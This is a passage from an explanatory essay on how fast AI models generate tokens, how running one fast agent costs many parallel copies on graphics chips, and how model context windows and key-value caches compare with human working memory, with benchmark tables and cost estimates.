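| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | SambaNova | 488 | Artificial Analysis |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | Cerebras | 1,694 to 1,779 | Artificial Analysis |
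| GLM-5 | 744 billion | Eight Nvidia B200s with TileRT | 494 | Shan and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Cerebras | 981 | VentureBeat |

Cerebras says it runs Gemma 35 times as fast as a typical service on graphics chips, which would mean the typical service generates about 53 tokens a second.

The square-root rule can't be applied directly to the largest models, because it is for models that use all their weights for every token. Gemma does this, but Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 use only a small part of theirs. Going by total size, Kimi K2.6 should run at less than a fifth of Gemma's speed on Cerebras hardware, but it runs at more than half. A model can apparently get much larger, and presumably more capable, without slowing down in proportion.

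Gemma writes 3,431 tokens a second, about 400 times as fast as clipped inner speech and about 37 times as fast as expanded inner speech. But it is a small model, roughly as capable as Claude Haiku 4.5 on Artificial Analysis's index, and is not comparable to a skilled professional thinking 400 times faster. The larger models in the table come closer to professional work, and were measured at 494 to 981 tokens a second, or roughly 60 to 120 times the speed of clipped inner speech.

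### How much faster could it get?

Current systems are far from being limited by the speed of light. Suppose a model needs 320 exchanges per token and the signal travels two metres each time. Light covers the total distance in about 2 microseconds, so distance alone would allow over 400,000 tokens a second. Real exchanges are much slower. Cerebras's newest system, the CS-4, can pass data from one wafer to the next in as little as 2 microseconds, according to Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip*. Light travels 600 metres in that time.

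In more extreme designs, the distance signals travel would also limit speed. One commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* proposed a machine with a separate multiplier for every weight, and estimated that it could run each layer about a million times as fast as the brain. For a model with 175 billion weights, it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. A second commenter replied that a single chip with enough multipliers for a brain-sized model would be over a kilometre across, so the speed of light would limit its clock to about 300,000 cycles a second, against more than a billion for an ordinary chip. The first answered that engineers would use thousands of separate chips with optical links. That would keep the clocks fast, but signals would still have to cross the machine before it finished a token. The first commenter also expected owners to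 get much more value from slower systems that share their hardware, which is probably a bigger obstacle than distance.

The essayist Gwern lists ten ways to make language models run faster in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025). Several would speed up the hardware, such as higher clock rates with stronger cooling, more specialised chips, weights built into the circuits, and computing with light. Others would make the model smaller or merge its layers. The rest would reduce the number of steps, for example by shortening the model's reasoning or having it write in a programming language that needs fewer tokens. In a Cerebras demonstration, a model wrote a program in 1,500 milliseconds, and Gwern wouldn't be surprised if these changes together cut that to about 10 milliseconds.

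Two items on the list have since been tested in practice. Taalas built a model into a chip, but this reduced the model's quality. The CS-4 doubles the speed per user of the CS-3, and *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) attributes the gain to more power and a higher clock rate on the same generation of wafer. The full 150-fold improvement is still a guess. It assumes that the gains multiply, although some overlap, and that a model would keep its abilities after repeated shrinking. Part of the improvement would come from writing fewer tokens, which would finish the program sooner without raising tokens per second.

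Cerebras's own plans are more modest. Gear Live reports that the company is aiming for up to 10,000 tokens a second in 2027 on models such as Gemma 4 31B, and up to 5,000 on leading models. The Gemma target is about three times the speed Artificial Analysis measured on Nvidia's Groq system in August 2026. The target for leading models is about five times the speed of Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras hardware, and the company would have to reach it with models that are likely to be larger.

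## Why graphics chips favour many copies, and what speed costs in copies

Running one agent fast leaves most of a graphics chip's arithmetic capacity idle. The owner could have used that capacity to run other copies, so a faster agent means fewer copies, though how many fewer varies widely. Over some ranges of speed, an agent can run four times as fast if the owner gives up four copies, which is the best rate one could hope for. Near the limit of what the chips can do, making an agent only twice as fast can mean giving up more than 40 copies.

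### What a batch costs

The 2022 estimate of 0.7 milliseconds per forward pass starts from a small example with 16 matrices of weights, each 4,096 by 4,096. At two bytes per weight, they occupy half a gigabyte, which fits easily on one Nvidia A100. To process one token, the chip multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by each matrix in turn. It needs about 330 microseconds to fetch the weights from memory but only 1.6 microseconds to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are busy 0.5% of the time.

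If the chip is given 256 lists at once, one from each of 256 conversations, it still fetches each weight only once, then uses it 256 times. The extra inputs and outputs raise memory traffic by about a tenth, so it takes about 350 microseconds. Arithmetic rises 256-fold and takes about 400 microseconds. The chip can do both at the same time, so the whole batch takes about 400 microseconds, which is 70 microseconds longer than the original conversation's list would take alone.

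An owner who shuts down 255 of these 256 agents therefore makes the last one only about 20% faster.

Erdil gives a formula for the batch size at which fetching the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long:

batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For the A100 in the example, the formula gives a batch size of 208. A smaller batch makes each token more expensive without making it arrive sooner. Tokens from a larger batch arrive later and are no cheaper, so an operator with more customers than a batch of 208 can serve does better to start a second set of chips. The formula covers the simplest case, a single chip working on short texts. Longer texts complicate it because each copy needs memory that it can't share with the rest of the batch.

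Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches to keep the chips busy. If a model has 32 times as many experts (the blocks of weights it chooses among) as it uses for any one token, the chips fetch only one thirty-second of the expert weights per pass for a lone agent. Erdil's formula puts that share at 64% for a batch of 32 and 96% for a batch of 100, assuming the choices are random. Each token still needs only a little arithmetic, so keeping an A100 fully busy would take a batch of up to about 6,700. The design suits a lone agent because few weights have to be fetched, but running one means giving up even more copies than with other models.

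### Would human-level AI arrive as a crowd?

The blogger Jacob Cannell based a prediction about human-level AI on this property of graphics chips. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) quotes his central figure, that a chip of about 2022 could do up to 10^15 simple operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from memory, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The ratio was close to 1 to 1 in the best years of ordinary processors. Engineers call the slow supply of data from memory the von Neumann bottleneck, and it comes from keeping memory and arithmetic in separate places. The brain avoids it because each synapse, a connection between two neurons, both stores information and computes with it.

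In forum discussions, Cannell argued from this that there would be many minds at once. A graphics chip does roughly as many operations a second as a brain but has about 1,000 times less memory, so a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 chips just to hold it. Those chips could do enough arithmetic for 1,000 brains, but only if they used each weight they fetched for about 1,000 instances of the network. Anyone who could afford one such mind would therefore get about 1,000 of them, all running at about human speed.

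Cannell had put an earlier version into a formula:

efficiency × operations per second = instances × updates per second × synapses

A good graphics chip of 2015 did about a trillion operations a second. Cannell estimated that it could use all of them to run 100 copies of a network with a billion synapses, each at 10 updates a second. If the chip ran one copy instead of 100, that copy might reach about 50 updates a second, five times as fast, but it would use only 5% of the chip's capacity.

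One reader questioned whether Cannell's proposal needed many copies. Suppose a chip matches the brain's operations per second but has 300 times less memory. The proposal seemed to be to run 300 clones of one mind on 300 chips, each at normal speed, and to keep merging their thoughts into one working memory. The reader doubted that 300 simultaneous thoughts would be worth much more than one if they all had to pass through the same working memory, and asked why not use the 300 chips to run a single mind at 300 times human speed.

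Cannell answered that the chips could run a lone brain-like network at normal speed at best. They reach their rated speed only when they multiply many lists of numbers by the same weights at once, and a lone network supplies one list at a time. Cannell attributed the limit to the memory inside each chip rather than to delays between chips, which the reader had wondered about.

The arithmetic supports Cannell here. A network that fills its chips' memory can update at most once each time the chips read through that memory. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to do this, so the network gets at most about 42 updates a second, whether it fills 300 chips or 3,000. Cannell took 10 to 100 updates a second as a realistic rate for a brain-sized network, so 42 is about normal speed.

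Cannell went further in another discussion, saying that even a million chips would not run one such mind 1,000 times faster. That is too strong, at least as a point about memory. Spreading the network over ten times as many chips leaves each with a tenth as much to read, so the network can run up to ten times as fast until delays between chips limit its speed. A better objection is that the same million chips could run a million instances at normal speed, and few owners would give all of those up for one mind 1,000 times faster.

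The gap between arithmetic and memory certainly applies to the language models that people use, since it is a property of the chips. The assumed network size may not. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Cannell assumed that a human-level mind would need a comparable amount of memory.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* disputes this. It argues that at least a tenth of the cortex probably stores the kind of information that a 2022 language model also stored, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that this compresses to about 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold only about 10 gigabytes. A gaming card reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of that 100 times a second and run a mind at human speed without having to run many copies. A later correction to the post raised the figure to 100 gigabytes or less, partly because of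 people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At 100 gigabytes, the card could read everything only ten times a second, and the memories would no longer fit on it.

According to the post, Cannell objected that compressing memories into less space means it takes more arithmetic to use them. The post replies that GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly, seemed to get about ten times as much thinking out of each operation as the cortex does. That comparison is very rough, because nobody knows how to measure either side of it. The models of 2026 are better evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, about a sixtieth of the number of synapses in a brain. At four bits per weight, three of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips could just about hold the weights, so running such a model doesn't require 1,000 chips, whatever abilities it still lacks.

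Cannell's argument also assumed a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself at every step, as the brain does. Its steps have to happen one after another. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, escape this when they read, since they can take in many tokens at once. Cannell acknowledged this, and said that transformers gain a huge speedup from it at the price of limiting how far a network can build on its own earlier states. But a transformer loses the advantage when it writes, and the chip is back to fetching all the weights for a single step unless other conversations share them. (Speculative decoding recovers a little of the advantage.)

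For an agent that thinks by writing, Cannell was right to expect many copies, but the prediction of near-human speed has been less accurate. A brain-sized network would have run slowly because it needed all its chips' memory, whereas a language model can use a small set of chips and still produce 50 or 100 tokens a second for each copy in a large batch. That is 6 to 12 times the speed of clipped inner speech, though an agent may still take longer than a person over a whole task. Cannell expected the memory constraint to weaken once engineers built chips that combined memory and arithmetic as synapses do. Groq and Cerebras chips, which place memory beside the processor cores, are a partial step in that direction.

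### Trading copies for speed

Shutting down most of the copies in a batch is a poor way to speed up the rest. Spreading the model over more chips works much better.

In the 16-matrix example, one A100 takes about 25 microseconds per matrix with a batch of 256. If four A100s each take a quarter of the matrix, a block 2,048 weights wide, each matrix takes about 6 microseconds and all 256 agents run four times as fast. Working separately, the four chips could have run 1,024 agents at the original speed. Splitting the matrix therefore gives the owner a quarter as many agents, each four times as fast, with the same total throughput.

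This can't continue forever, because as the blocks shrink, each chip does less arithmetic for every number it has to receive, fetch or send. At some block size, moving the data takes as long as the arithmetic. With smaller blocks, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time because the data arrives too slowly.

The 2022 analysis worked out what happens then. Suppose a chip handles a block m weights wide for a batch of b conversations. The arithmetic is proportional to m × m × b. The weights it has to fetch are proportional to m × m, and the inputs and outputs to m × b. If the operator halves both the block width and the batch, the arithmetic falls to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. The step takes a quarter of the time, and the arithmetic units are busy for half of it. For any factor k:

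- each agent runs k² times as fast
- total throughput falls to 1/k of what it was
- the number of agents on the same chips falls to 1/k³

With k = 2, eight copies become one that runs four times as fast, and with k = 10, 1,000 copies become one that runs 100 times as fast. The cost per token therefore rises only as the square root of speed, which is a generous rate. At that rate, the fast mode, with 2.5 times the speed, would cost about 1.6 times as much to run, but customers paid six times as much.

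The 2023 forecast of language models in 2030 applied the rule to a whole workforce. It estimated that the computing power used to train such a model could run it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies would finish that work in 2.4 months. The forecast also estimated that, with k = 5, the developer could instead run 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed, and each would do a year's work in three days.

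The sum counts computation correctly, but it is wrong about chips if the reader takes the two options as uses of the same chips. By the k³ rule, chips that run 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed can run only 14,400 at 125 times. In three days those 14,400 would do 14,400 years of work. Completing all 360,000 years would take them 25 such periods, or the same 2.4 months as before. To finish in three days, the developer would need 25 times as many chips.

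| | Copies | Speed against a person | Time | Years of work done | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,800,000 | 5 times | 2.4 months | 1,800,000 | 1 set |
| Same chips, k = 5 | 14,400 | 125 times | 3 days | 14,400 | 1 set |
| Same chips, left running | 14,400 | 125 times | 2.4 months | 360,000 | 1 set |
| The forecast's version | 360,000 | 125 times | 3 days | 360,000 | 25 sets |

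Even the starting point is generous. Elsewhere the forecast estimates that the developer would have enough chips after training to run about 1.5 million copies at human speed. The same chips could run 300,000 copies at five times human speed, or 2,400 at 125 times. The forecast's point about fast workers still holds with this much smaller workforce, because 2,400 researchers who each did a year's thinking in three days would be a remarkable asset.

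### Where the good rate ends

According to the 2023 forecast, the rule should hold for speedups of at least 100 times. On graphics chips, it fails at much smaller speedups because of the delays Erdil found when chips exchange their results.

Using the forecast's own measure, 125 times human speed is about 1,050 tokens a second. Erdil's simplified formula gives a maximum of 234 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B on H100s, and 56 for a model of GPT-4's reported design, which would need 173 chips to reach it. The 70-billion-weight model could therefore go from 5 times human speed to about 28 times, and no further at any price. The model of GPT-4's size would barely get past 6. (Cerebras's 981 tokens a second on Kimi K2.6 comes close to the forecast's speed, but on different hardware with different costs.)

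On an H100 server, a batch of 100 conversations per chip can add 16 microseconds to each of the hundreds of exchanges between chips needed for every token. To go fast, the operator has to shrink the batch, so each fetch of the weights serves fewer agents, which raises the cost per token. In Erdil's simplest model, the links between chips can carry unlimited data, and an agent could run at its maximum speed for only about three times the lowest possible cost per token. Erdil calls this result unrealistic.

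### Exchange rates measured in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures how many agents a machine can run at a given speed. For most of the period when people were arguing about fast minds, nobody published such measurements. The benchmark replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software, some of them 200 turns long. It doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the system misses its speed target, then searches for the largest number the system can sustain. Three quarters of requests must meet the target. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Artificial Analysis set targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second and reported the number of agents per megawatt of electricity the chips use.

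According to Nvidia, a rack of its GB300 chips supports 61,400 agents per megawatt at the slowest target, or 57.5 per chip, while the older H200 supports 2,600 per megawatt, or 1.4 per chip. Nvidia's technical post gives this target as 30 tokens a second, but its announcement and Artificial Analysis both give 20. At 20 tokens a second, each agent writes at a little over twice the speed of clipped inner speech. The benchmark inserts pauses of up to five seconds, with a median of about one, instead of running the agents' tools, so no agent has to wait an hour for a program to finish.

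A single count for each target says little about the rate of exchange between targets. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now makes the whole curve of throughput against speed the main result. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72*, from a research firm that tests AI chips, gives a curve of this kind for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, again using recorded coding sessions. At 75 tokens a second for each user, each chip handles 55,496 tokens a second in total. At 100 it handles 65,387, at 150 it handles 18,646, and at 200 only 3,017. (The totals are this high presumably because they include the text the agents read, most of which the system has stored from earlier turns.)

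Raising the speed from 75 to 100 tokens a second doesn't seem to reduce total throughput. The total is slightly higher at 100, probably because of which set-ups the firm had tested. It can't be a real benefit of going faster, since a system that delivers 100 tokens a second also satisfies someone who asked for 75. After 100, the curve drops steeply. Doubling the speed to 200 cuts total throughput to about a twenty-second of what it was, and each remaining agent uses twice as many tokens a second, so the owner gives up about 43 copies for each fast one, compared with about three under the k² rule.

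The same calculation gives the following rates for other measurements. SemiAnalysis also compared GB300 with AMD's MI355X on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Shan and colleagues report the widest range of speeds, for one conventional set-up.

| Hardware | Tokens a second per agent | Speed gain | Fall in throughput | Copies given up per fast copy | By the k² rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 100 to 150 | 1.5 times | 3.5 times | 5 | 2 |
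| GB200 | 100 to 200 | 2 times | 22 times | 43 | 3 |
| GB300 | 78 to 170 | 2.2 times | 7.7 times | 17 | 3 |
| AMD MI355X | 78 to 170 | 2.2 times | 6.7 times | 15 | 3 |
| Set-up in Shan and colleagues | 25 to 260 | 10 times | 30 times | 307 | 34 |

For large speedups, all of these rates are several times worse than the rule. Cannell's guess that a fivefold speedup on a 2015 chip would mean giving up 100 copies looks surprisingly good beside them, whereas the rule would have given 11.

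Running a copy faster doesn't always mean giving up so many others. In one of Shan and colleagues' tests, TileRT, the program that serves one request at a time, ran GLM-5.1 at 340 tokens a second on eight B200 chips. The fastest conventional result on the same test was 181 tokens a second, on GB300. At 154 tokens a second, the GB300 system had about 50% more throughput per chip than TileRT. Going from that setting to TileRT replaces 3.3 copies with one that is 2.2 times as fast, almost exactly what the k² rule predicts. The match is surely a coincidence, since the two results come from different chips and different software. But the comparison suggests that much of the loss in copies comes from software written for large batches, and that engineers can reduce it without new hardware.

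Newer hardware also improves the trade-off between speed and copies. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that a GB300 rack has 20 times the throughput of H100s at 40 tokens a second, and 100 times at 120. Tripling an agent's speed over this range therefore reduces the number of copies by a factor five times as large on H100s as on the GB300 rack. Cerebras and Groq machines can serve several users at once at speeds where a graphics chip could barely serve one. But their limited memory restricts how many copies they can run, since each copy needs some of it. A single Blackwell Ultra chip has more than six times as much memory as a whole Cerebras wafer.

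An owner of graphics chips can also change the mix of many slower agents and a few fast ones. Shan and colleagues point out that such chips can switch between large batches and very fast service hour by hour through software alone, so the owner could run many agents in the morning and a few fast ones in the afternoon. A buyer of specialised machines has to guess the right proportion in advance, and might need months to rearrange the racks if the guess is wrong.

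## Whether AI agents have more working memory than people

A person can keep about four things in mind at once, while a leading AI model of late 2026 can take in about ten books. The model clearly has access to far more text, but it is much less clear whether it can relate more things to each other in a single step of thought, which is mostly what people need working memory for.

### Human working memory

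Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment, such as the digit to carry in a sum or the start of a long sentence they are still reading. The psychologist George Miller reported in *The Magical Number Seven* (1956) that people who hear a list once can usually repeat about seven items. In one experiment, people could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) and still about five one-syllable words, although each word carried roughly ten times as much information as a digit. Miller concluded that the limit depends on the number of chunks, meaning familiar units that a person treats as one thing, and hardly at all on how much information each chunk contains.

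Practice makes chunks bigger. A beginner in telegraphy hears each dot and dash separately, then learns to hear letters, words and eventually whole phrases. Miller also describes a colleague, Sidney Smith, who practiced renaming groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 111 became 7. Smith eventually repeated about 40 binary digits without an error. He could hold 12 of the renamed digits, which stood for 36 binary digits when each replaced a group of three.

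Chess players seem to do something similar. On the classic account, which *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* summarises, experts remember a position better than novices because their chunks contain more pieces, not because they hold more chunks. Shuffling the pieces removes most of this advantage, but not all of it. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled studies from several fields and found a moderate link between expertise and memory for random material, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

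Seven items is probably too high an estimate of working memory's capacity, because people silently repeat lists to help remember them. Cowan (2010), in *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the limit of the central memory store at three to five meaningful items in young adults. In experiments described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Chen and Cowan prevented silent repetition, and participants recalled about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a well-learned pair.

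Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that working memory is limited by the ability to keep track of which item goes where. Participants memorised lists of words and then had to recall one, chosen at random. They made more mistakes on longer lists, nearly always by giving another word from the same list, because they remembered the words but not where each one went.

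### What a million tokens amounts to

A language model's closest equivalent to working memory is its context window, the most text it can take into account at once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, according to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the same size for OpenAI's model and equates it to about 1,500 A4 pages. That is about 750,000 words, which would take a person almost 42 hours to read.

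A context window is more like a desk with ten open books than like working memory. Someone at that desk has 750,000 words within reach, but nobody would count them as working memory. So dividing a model's million tokens by the four items a person can hold in mind doesn't show that the model has 250,000 times as much working memory. The model does have one large advantage over the person at the desk, because it can consult every page again for each token it writes.

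A language model uses earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, the model weights every earlier token by how relevant it seems, then takes the weighted average of what those tokens contain. This works well for finding one fact in a thousand pages, because nearly all the weight can go to the tokens that contain it, but less well for a question that depends on thousands of scattered items, because the model has to blend them or process them over many tokens.

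### Finding text and relating it

The newest models almost always find the right passage in a long text. OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark uses a long conversation in which the user makes eight very similar requests, and the model has to reproduce its answer to one of them. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text and 96.3% with 512,000 to a million.

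*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on several kinds of task, with texts from 8,000 to a million tokens long. On the eight-needle retrieval test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85 over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but 50 when the average included lengths up to a million. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 88 to 47. Across all the tasks, extending the range to a million tokens lowered scores by 24% on average, and by 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, the steadiest model. Some of the largest drops were in models whose context windows were too short for the full text, because the testers cut out the middle to make it fit.

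Relating items is harder to test, since most realistic questions mix it with finding them. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, separate the two with lists of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, which take up 128,000 tokens. The basic task is to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. The harder versions ask for the longest ordered run in the list, or add eight decoys, runs of five with one pair swapped. These are the scores with the models' reasoning set to high:

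| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the ordered run of five | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find the run of five among scattered decoys | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find it with the decoys clustered around it | 98% | 70% | 64% |

The two decoy tasks contain the same number of near-misses and differ only in where these appear. When the near-misses are together, the model can presumably go to that part of the list and check each candidate. When they are scattered, it has to keep track of candidates throughout the text, and even the best model almost always fails.

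A patient person with a pencil could do any of these tasks while holding only two strings and a running count in mind. At two seconds per pair, it would take about 14 hours. The models had to do much more of the comparing without writing it down, because they could write at most 16,000 tokens, too few to list all 26,000 strings. The main cause of failure was running out of tokens. A higher limit helped GPT-5.4, but its scores on the harder versions stayed below its score on the basic one. When Jain and Velingker let Opus 4.6 write up to 64,000 tokens on five lists it had failed, it either ran out again or wrote 50,000 or more and declined to answer. An agent allowed to run code would write a short program instead, so the result is better evidence about the model's memory than about how well an agent would do this job.

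Ordinary documents show a similar gap between the two abilities. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested an open coding model, Qwen3 Coder 480B, on questions that combine facts from several documents. Its accuracy fell from 93% with 32,000 tokens of text to 61% with 200,000. *CorpusQA* (2026) asked questions about whole collections, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% with 128,000 tokens to 51% with a million. Both models date from 2025, and those in the table from early 2026. Their successors may well do better, as GPT-6 Astra did at retrieval, but a high retrieval score is weak evidence of improvement in the other ability.

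### Giving models a psychologist's test

In the n-back task, a person sees a stream of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier, which quickly gets harder as N grows. An early study of GPT-3.5 put the model's capacity at about three, much like a person's. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) objected that some models may have misunderstood the instructions. Weak models made the errors expected of someone using a different N, while mid-level models such as GPT-3.5 started with the correct task and then drifted from it.

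Gong (2026) addressed most of that objection in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*. Gong gave 15 open models three solved examples and showed them the correct answers for all earlier letters, so that one mistake couldn't lead to the next. A model's answers fit a different N better than the assigned one in only 14 of 90 cases. The models still got much worse as N increased. On a scale where zero means guessing, the median score fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.52 at 6-back, and the largest model's score fell from 4.28 to 1.15.

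The models also made errors much like those of Oberauer's participants, who remembered the words but mixed up their positions. At 2-back, the models wrongly reported a match for 79% of letters that had appeared earlier but less or more than two places back, and for only 4% of other non-matches.

But a model can't have forgotten a letter that is still in its context, so Gong looked inside the model for the cause of its errors. When a model missed a true match, its attention was usually on the right letter. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state could also tell real matches from near ones almost perfectly, including on most trials where the model had answered wrongly. Focusing the attention more sharply raised the score by only 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of the other letters raised it by 0.60. The model had the information it needed, but the other letters interfered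 when it used that information.

These models have at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model, and they had to answer immediately. If a model could write down the last six letters before each answer, 6-back would probably be easy, as it would be for a person with a notepad. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports similar evidence. Three models could follow chains of updates up to several times as long as the longest row of identical items they could count. In a chain of updates, the current state can be written down at each step. Written reasoning did not improve the typical model's counting, since there is no way to mark a place in a row of identical items.

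A model, like a person, can get around a limited working memory by writing things down. The model writes faster and can consult all its notes at every step, but each token it writes adds to what the chips have to store.

### The key-value cache

The context window takes up far more room on the chips than the text does as a file. Attention works through many small units called heads, several in each layer. What they store about earlier text is the key-value cache, and it builds up as follows:

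1. When the model reads a token, each layer computes two kinds of lists of numbers from it. A key helps later tokens judge whether this one is relevant, and a value holds the information they get from it.
2. To write a new token, each head computes a query from the latest token and compares it with the keys of all the earlier ones.
3. The closer the match, the larger the weight. The head adds up the values in proportion to their weights and passes the result on.
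4. An earlier token's keys and values never change, because they depend only on the text before it. The program therefore keeps them, and computes new ones only for the new token.

Without the cache, the chips would have to process the whole text again for each token. Its size is easy to work out:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The formula includes a 2 because each token needs both a key and a value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each contains. *How fast can an LLM go?* applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, with one byte per number. The model has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, so each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 1 = 163,840 bytes, or about 164 kilobytes. As plain text, the same token would take four or five bytes.

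A million tokens would therefore need 164 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights, which take up 69 gigabytes at the same precision. (Meta didn't build Llama 3 for texts that long, but the formula shows what the design would need.)

### What long memory costs in copies

All the copies in a batch use the same weights, but each needs a cache for its own text. Eight H100 chips have 640 gigabytes of memory, so after loading the weights, the owner has about 571 gigabytes left for caches. The chips also have to read every cache, as well as the weights, for each round of new tokens. Counting only the time to read memory, the limits for Llama 3 70B are:

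| Text held by each copy | Cache per copy | Copies that fit | Tokens a second, per copy | Tokens a second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1.6 GB | 348 | 41 | 14,400 |
| 100,000 tokens | 16 GB | 34 | 42 | 1,430 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 164 GB | 3 | 47 | 140 |

With a hundred times as much text per copy, the same chips do about a hundredth of the work.

Long memory also changes the terms on which an owner can trade copies for speed. With short texts, an agent gains little when the others in its batch shut down. With a million tokens each, it gains much more, because most of the time goes on reading caches. If the owner shuts down two of the three copies, the chips have 233 gigabytes to read per token instead of 561, and the remaining copy runs up to 2.4 times as fast. Total throughput falls by only a fifth. For work that needs a whole library in view, then, one fast agent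 is a much better bargain than it is for answering letters. A hundred agents with a million tokens each would need 16.4 terabytes for their caches alone, or about 205 H100s. (If they all start from the same library, they can share the stored part they have in common, and the bill is smaller.)

The fastest machines are the least able to take advantage of this, because a single million-token cache would fill almost four Cerebras wafers.

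An agent also reuses its cache repeatedly, because the program resends the whole history to the model each time the agent uses a tool. In *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov describe how the internet company Cloudflare keeps caches between these turns and moves some of them from the chips to slower storage. One change to how it routed requests raised the share of input already in a cache at busy times from 60% to 80%. Prices show how much work this saves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million tokens of cached input. Once an agent has filled its window, another 500 steps would cost about $100 with the cache, against $4,000 if the model read everything afresh at each step.

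### Making the memory smaller

Engineers have already shrunk Llama's cache by having its 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads. Without the sharing, the cache for a million tokens would take 1.3 terabytes. They can shrink a cache further by storing each number in fewer bits, which reduces precision, or by storing a compact code from which the chips rebuild the keys and values, which takes extra arithmetic. The extra arithmetic is often worth it on a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory.

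A model with sparse attention attends to only some of the earlier tokens, which saves time on every step. It selects these tokens before fully processing the others, so it can miss a detail that matters only in combination with another. Scattered decoys would presumably cause such a model to make more mistakes.

Linear attention goes further and replaces the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size. Kimi-Linear-48B, which uses it in most of its layers, lost 22% of its overall score in Huang and colleagues' tests when the range extended to a million tokens, slightly less than the average loss. It had the lowest score of all 26 models on questions about realistic documents. The low score may have more to do with the model's small size than with its memory.

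When the context window fills up, many agents write a summary of the work so far and continue from that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says that each summary can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. An agent that has lost the reason for a failure may well try the same fix again. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can instead keep notes that carry over from one window to the next, and search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes.

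Notes and searches lose less, but only if the agent realises there is something to look for. They also take time. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), agents whose early material had dropped out of the window had to call their tools again to recover it. *AgentLongBench* (2026) compared models that had their full history in context with models that used add-on memory systems, which store the history elsewhere and fetch what looks relevant. The models with their full history in context did better at most lengths. The test's puzzles use every earlier clue as a premise, so failing to fetch one can ruin the whole deduction. Memory systems would do better on work that depends on only a few past decisions.

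### Learning that lasts

People can also get around a small working memory by learning. Smith had to practice to reach 40 binary digits, and the practice changed him. A new employee who has to look up everything in the first week will know most of it by the third month, which frees working memory for harder things.

A model in ordinary use has fixed weights and doesn't change in this way, but it can learn a good deal within its context. Huang and colleagues gave models a large block of labelled examples and asked them to label a new one, and GPT-5.2 scored 98 out of 100 with blocks of up to a million tokens. What the model learns takes up space in the cache for as long as the model needs it, and is lost when the context ends unless the agent has saved it in notes. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work on a problem for days. Its weights stay the same throughout, although its record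 of the work grows.

A developer could let each copy update its own weights from experience. If the changes were extensive, the chips would have to fetch a different set of weights for each copy. Each copy would then cost more to run, because the copies could no longer share one set.

Giving every copy the same update would take fewer resources than updating each one separately. The 2023 forecast of language models in 2030 repeats an argument, attributed to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that copies can learn from one another's experience this way. Each copy works out how its weights should change based on its recent experience, and a central server averages these changes and applies the result to all the copies. People can't do this because no two brains are wired alike, so they have to teach one another slowly through words. A million copies would gather 114 years of experience if each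 worked for an hour, and more than 2,500 years if each worked for a day at human speed.

The forecast predicts little waste from learning in parallel on this scale, because developers already average over millions of examples at a time in training. Beyond some point, more examples add little to each update, and that point depends on how varied the examples are. For example, a million copies of an agent answering similar letters would mostly learn the same thing.

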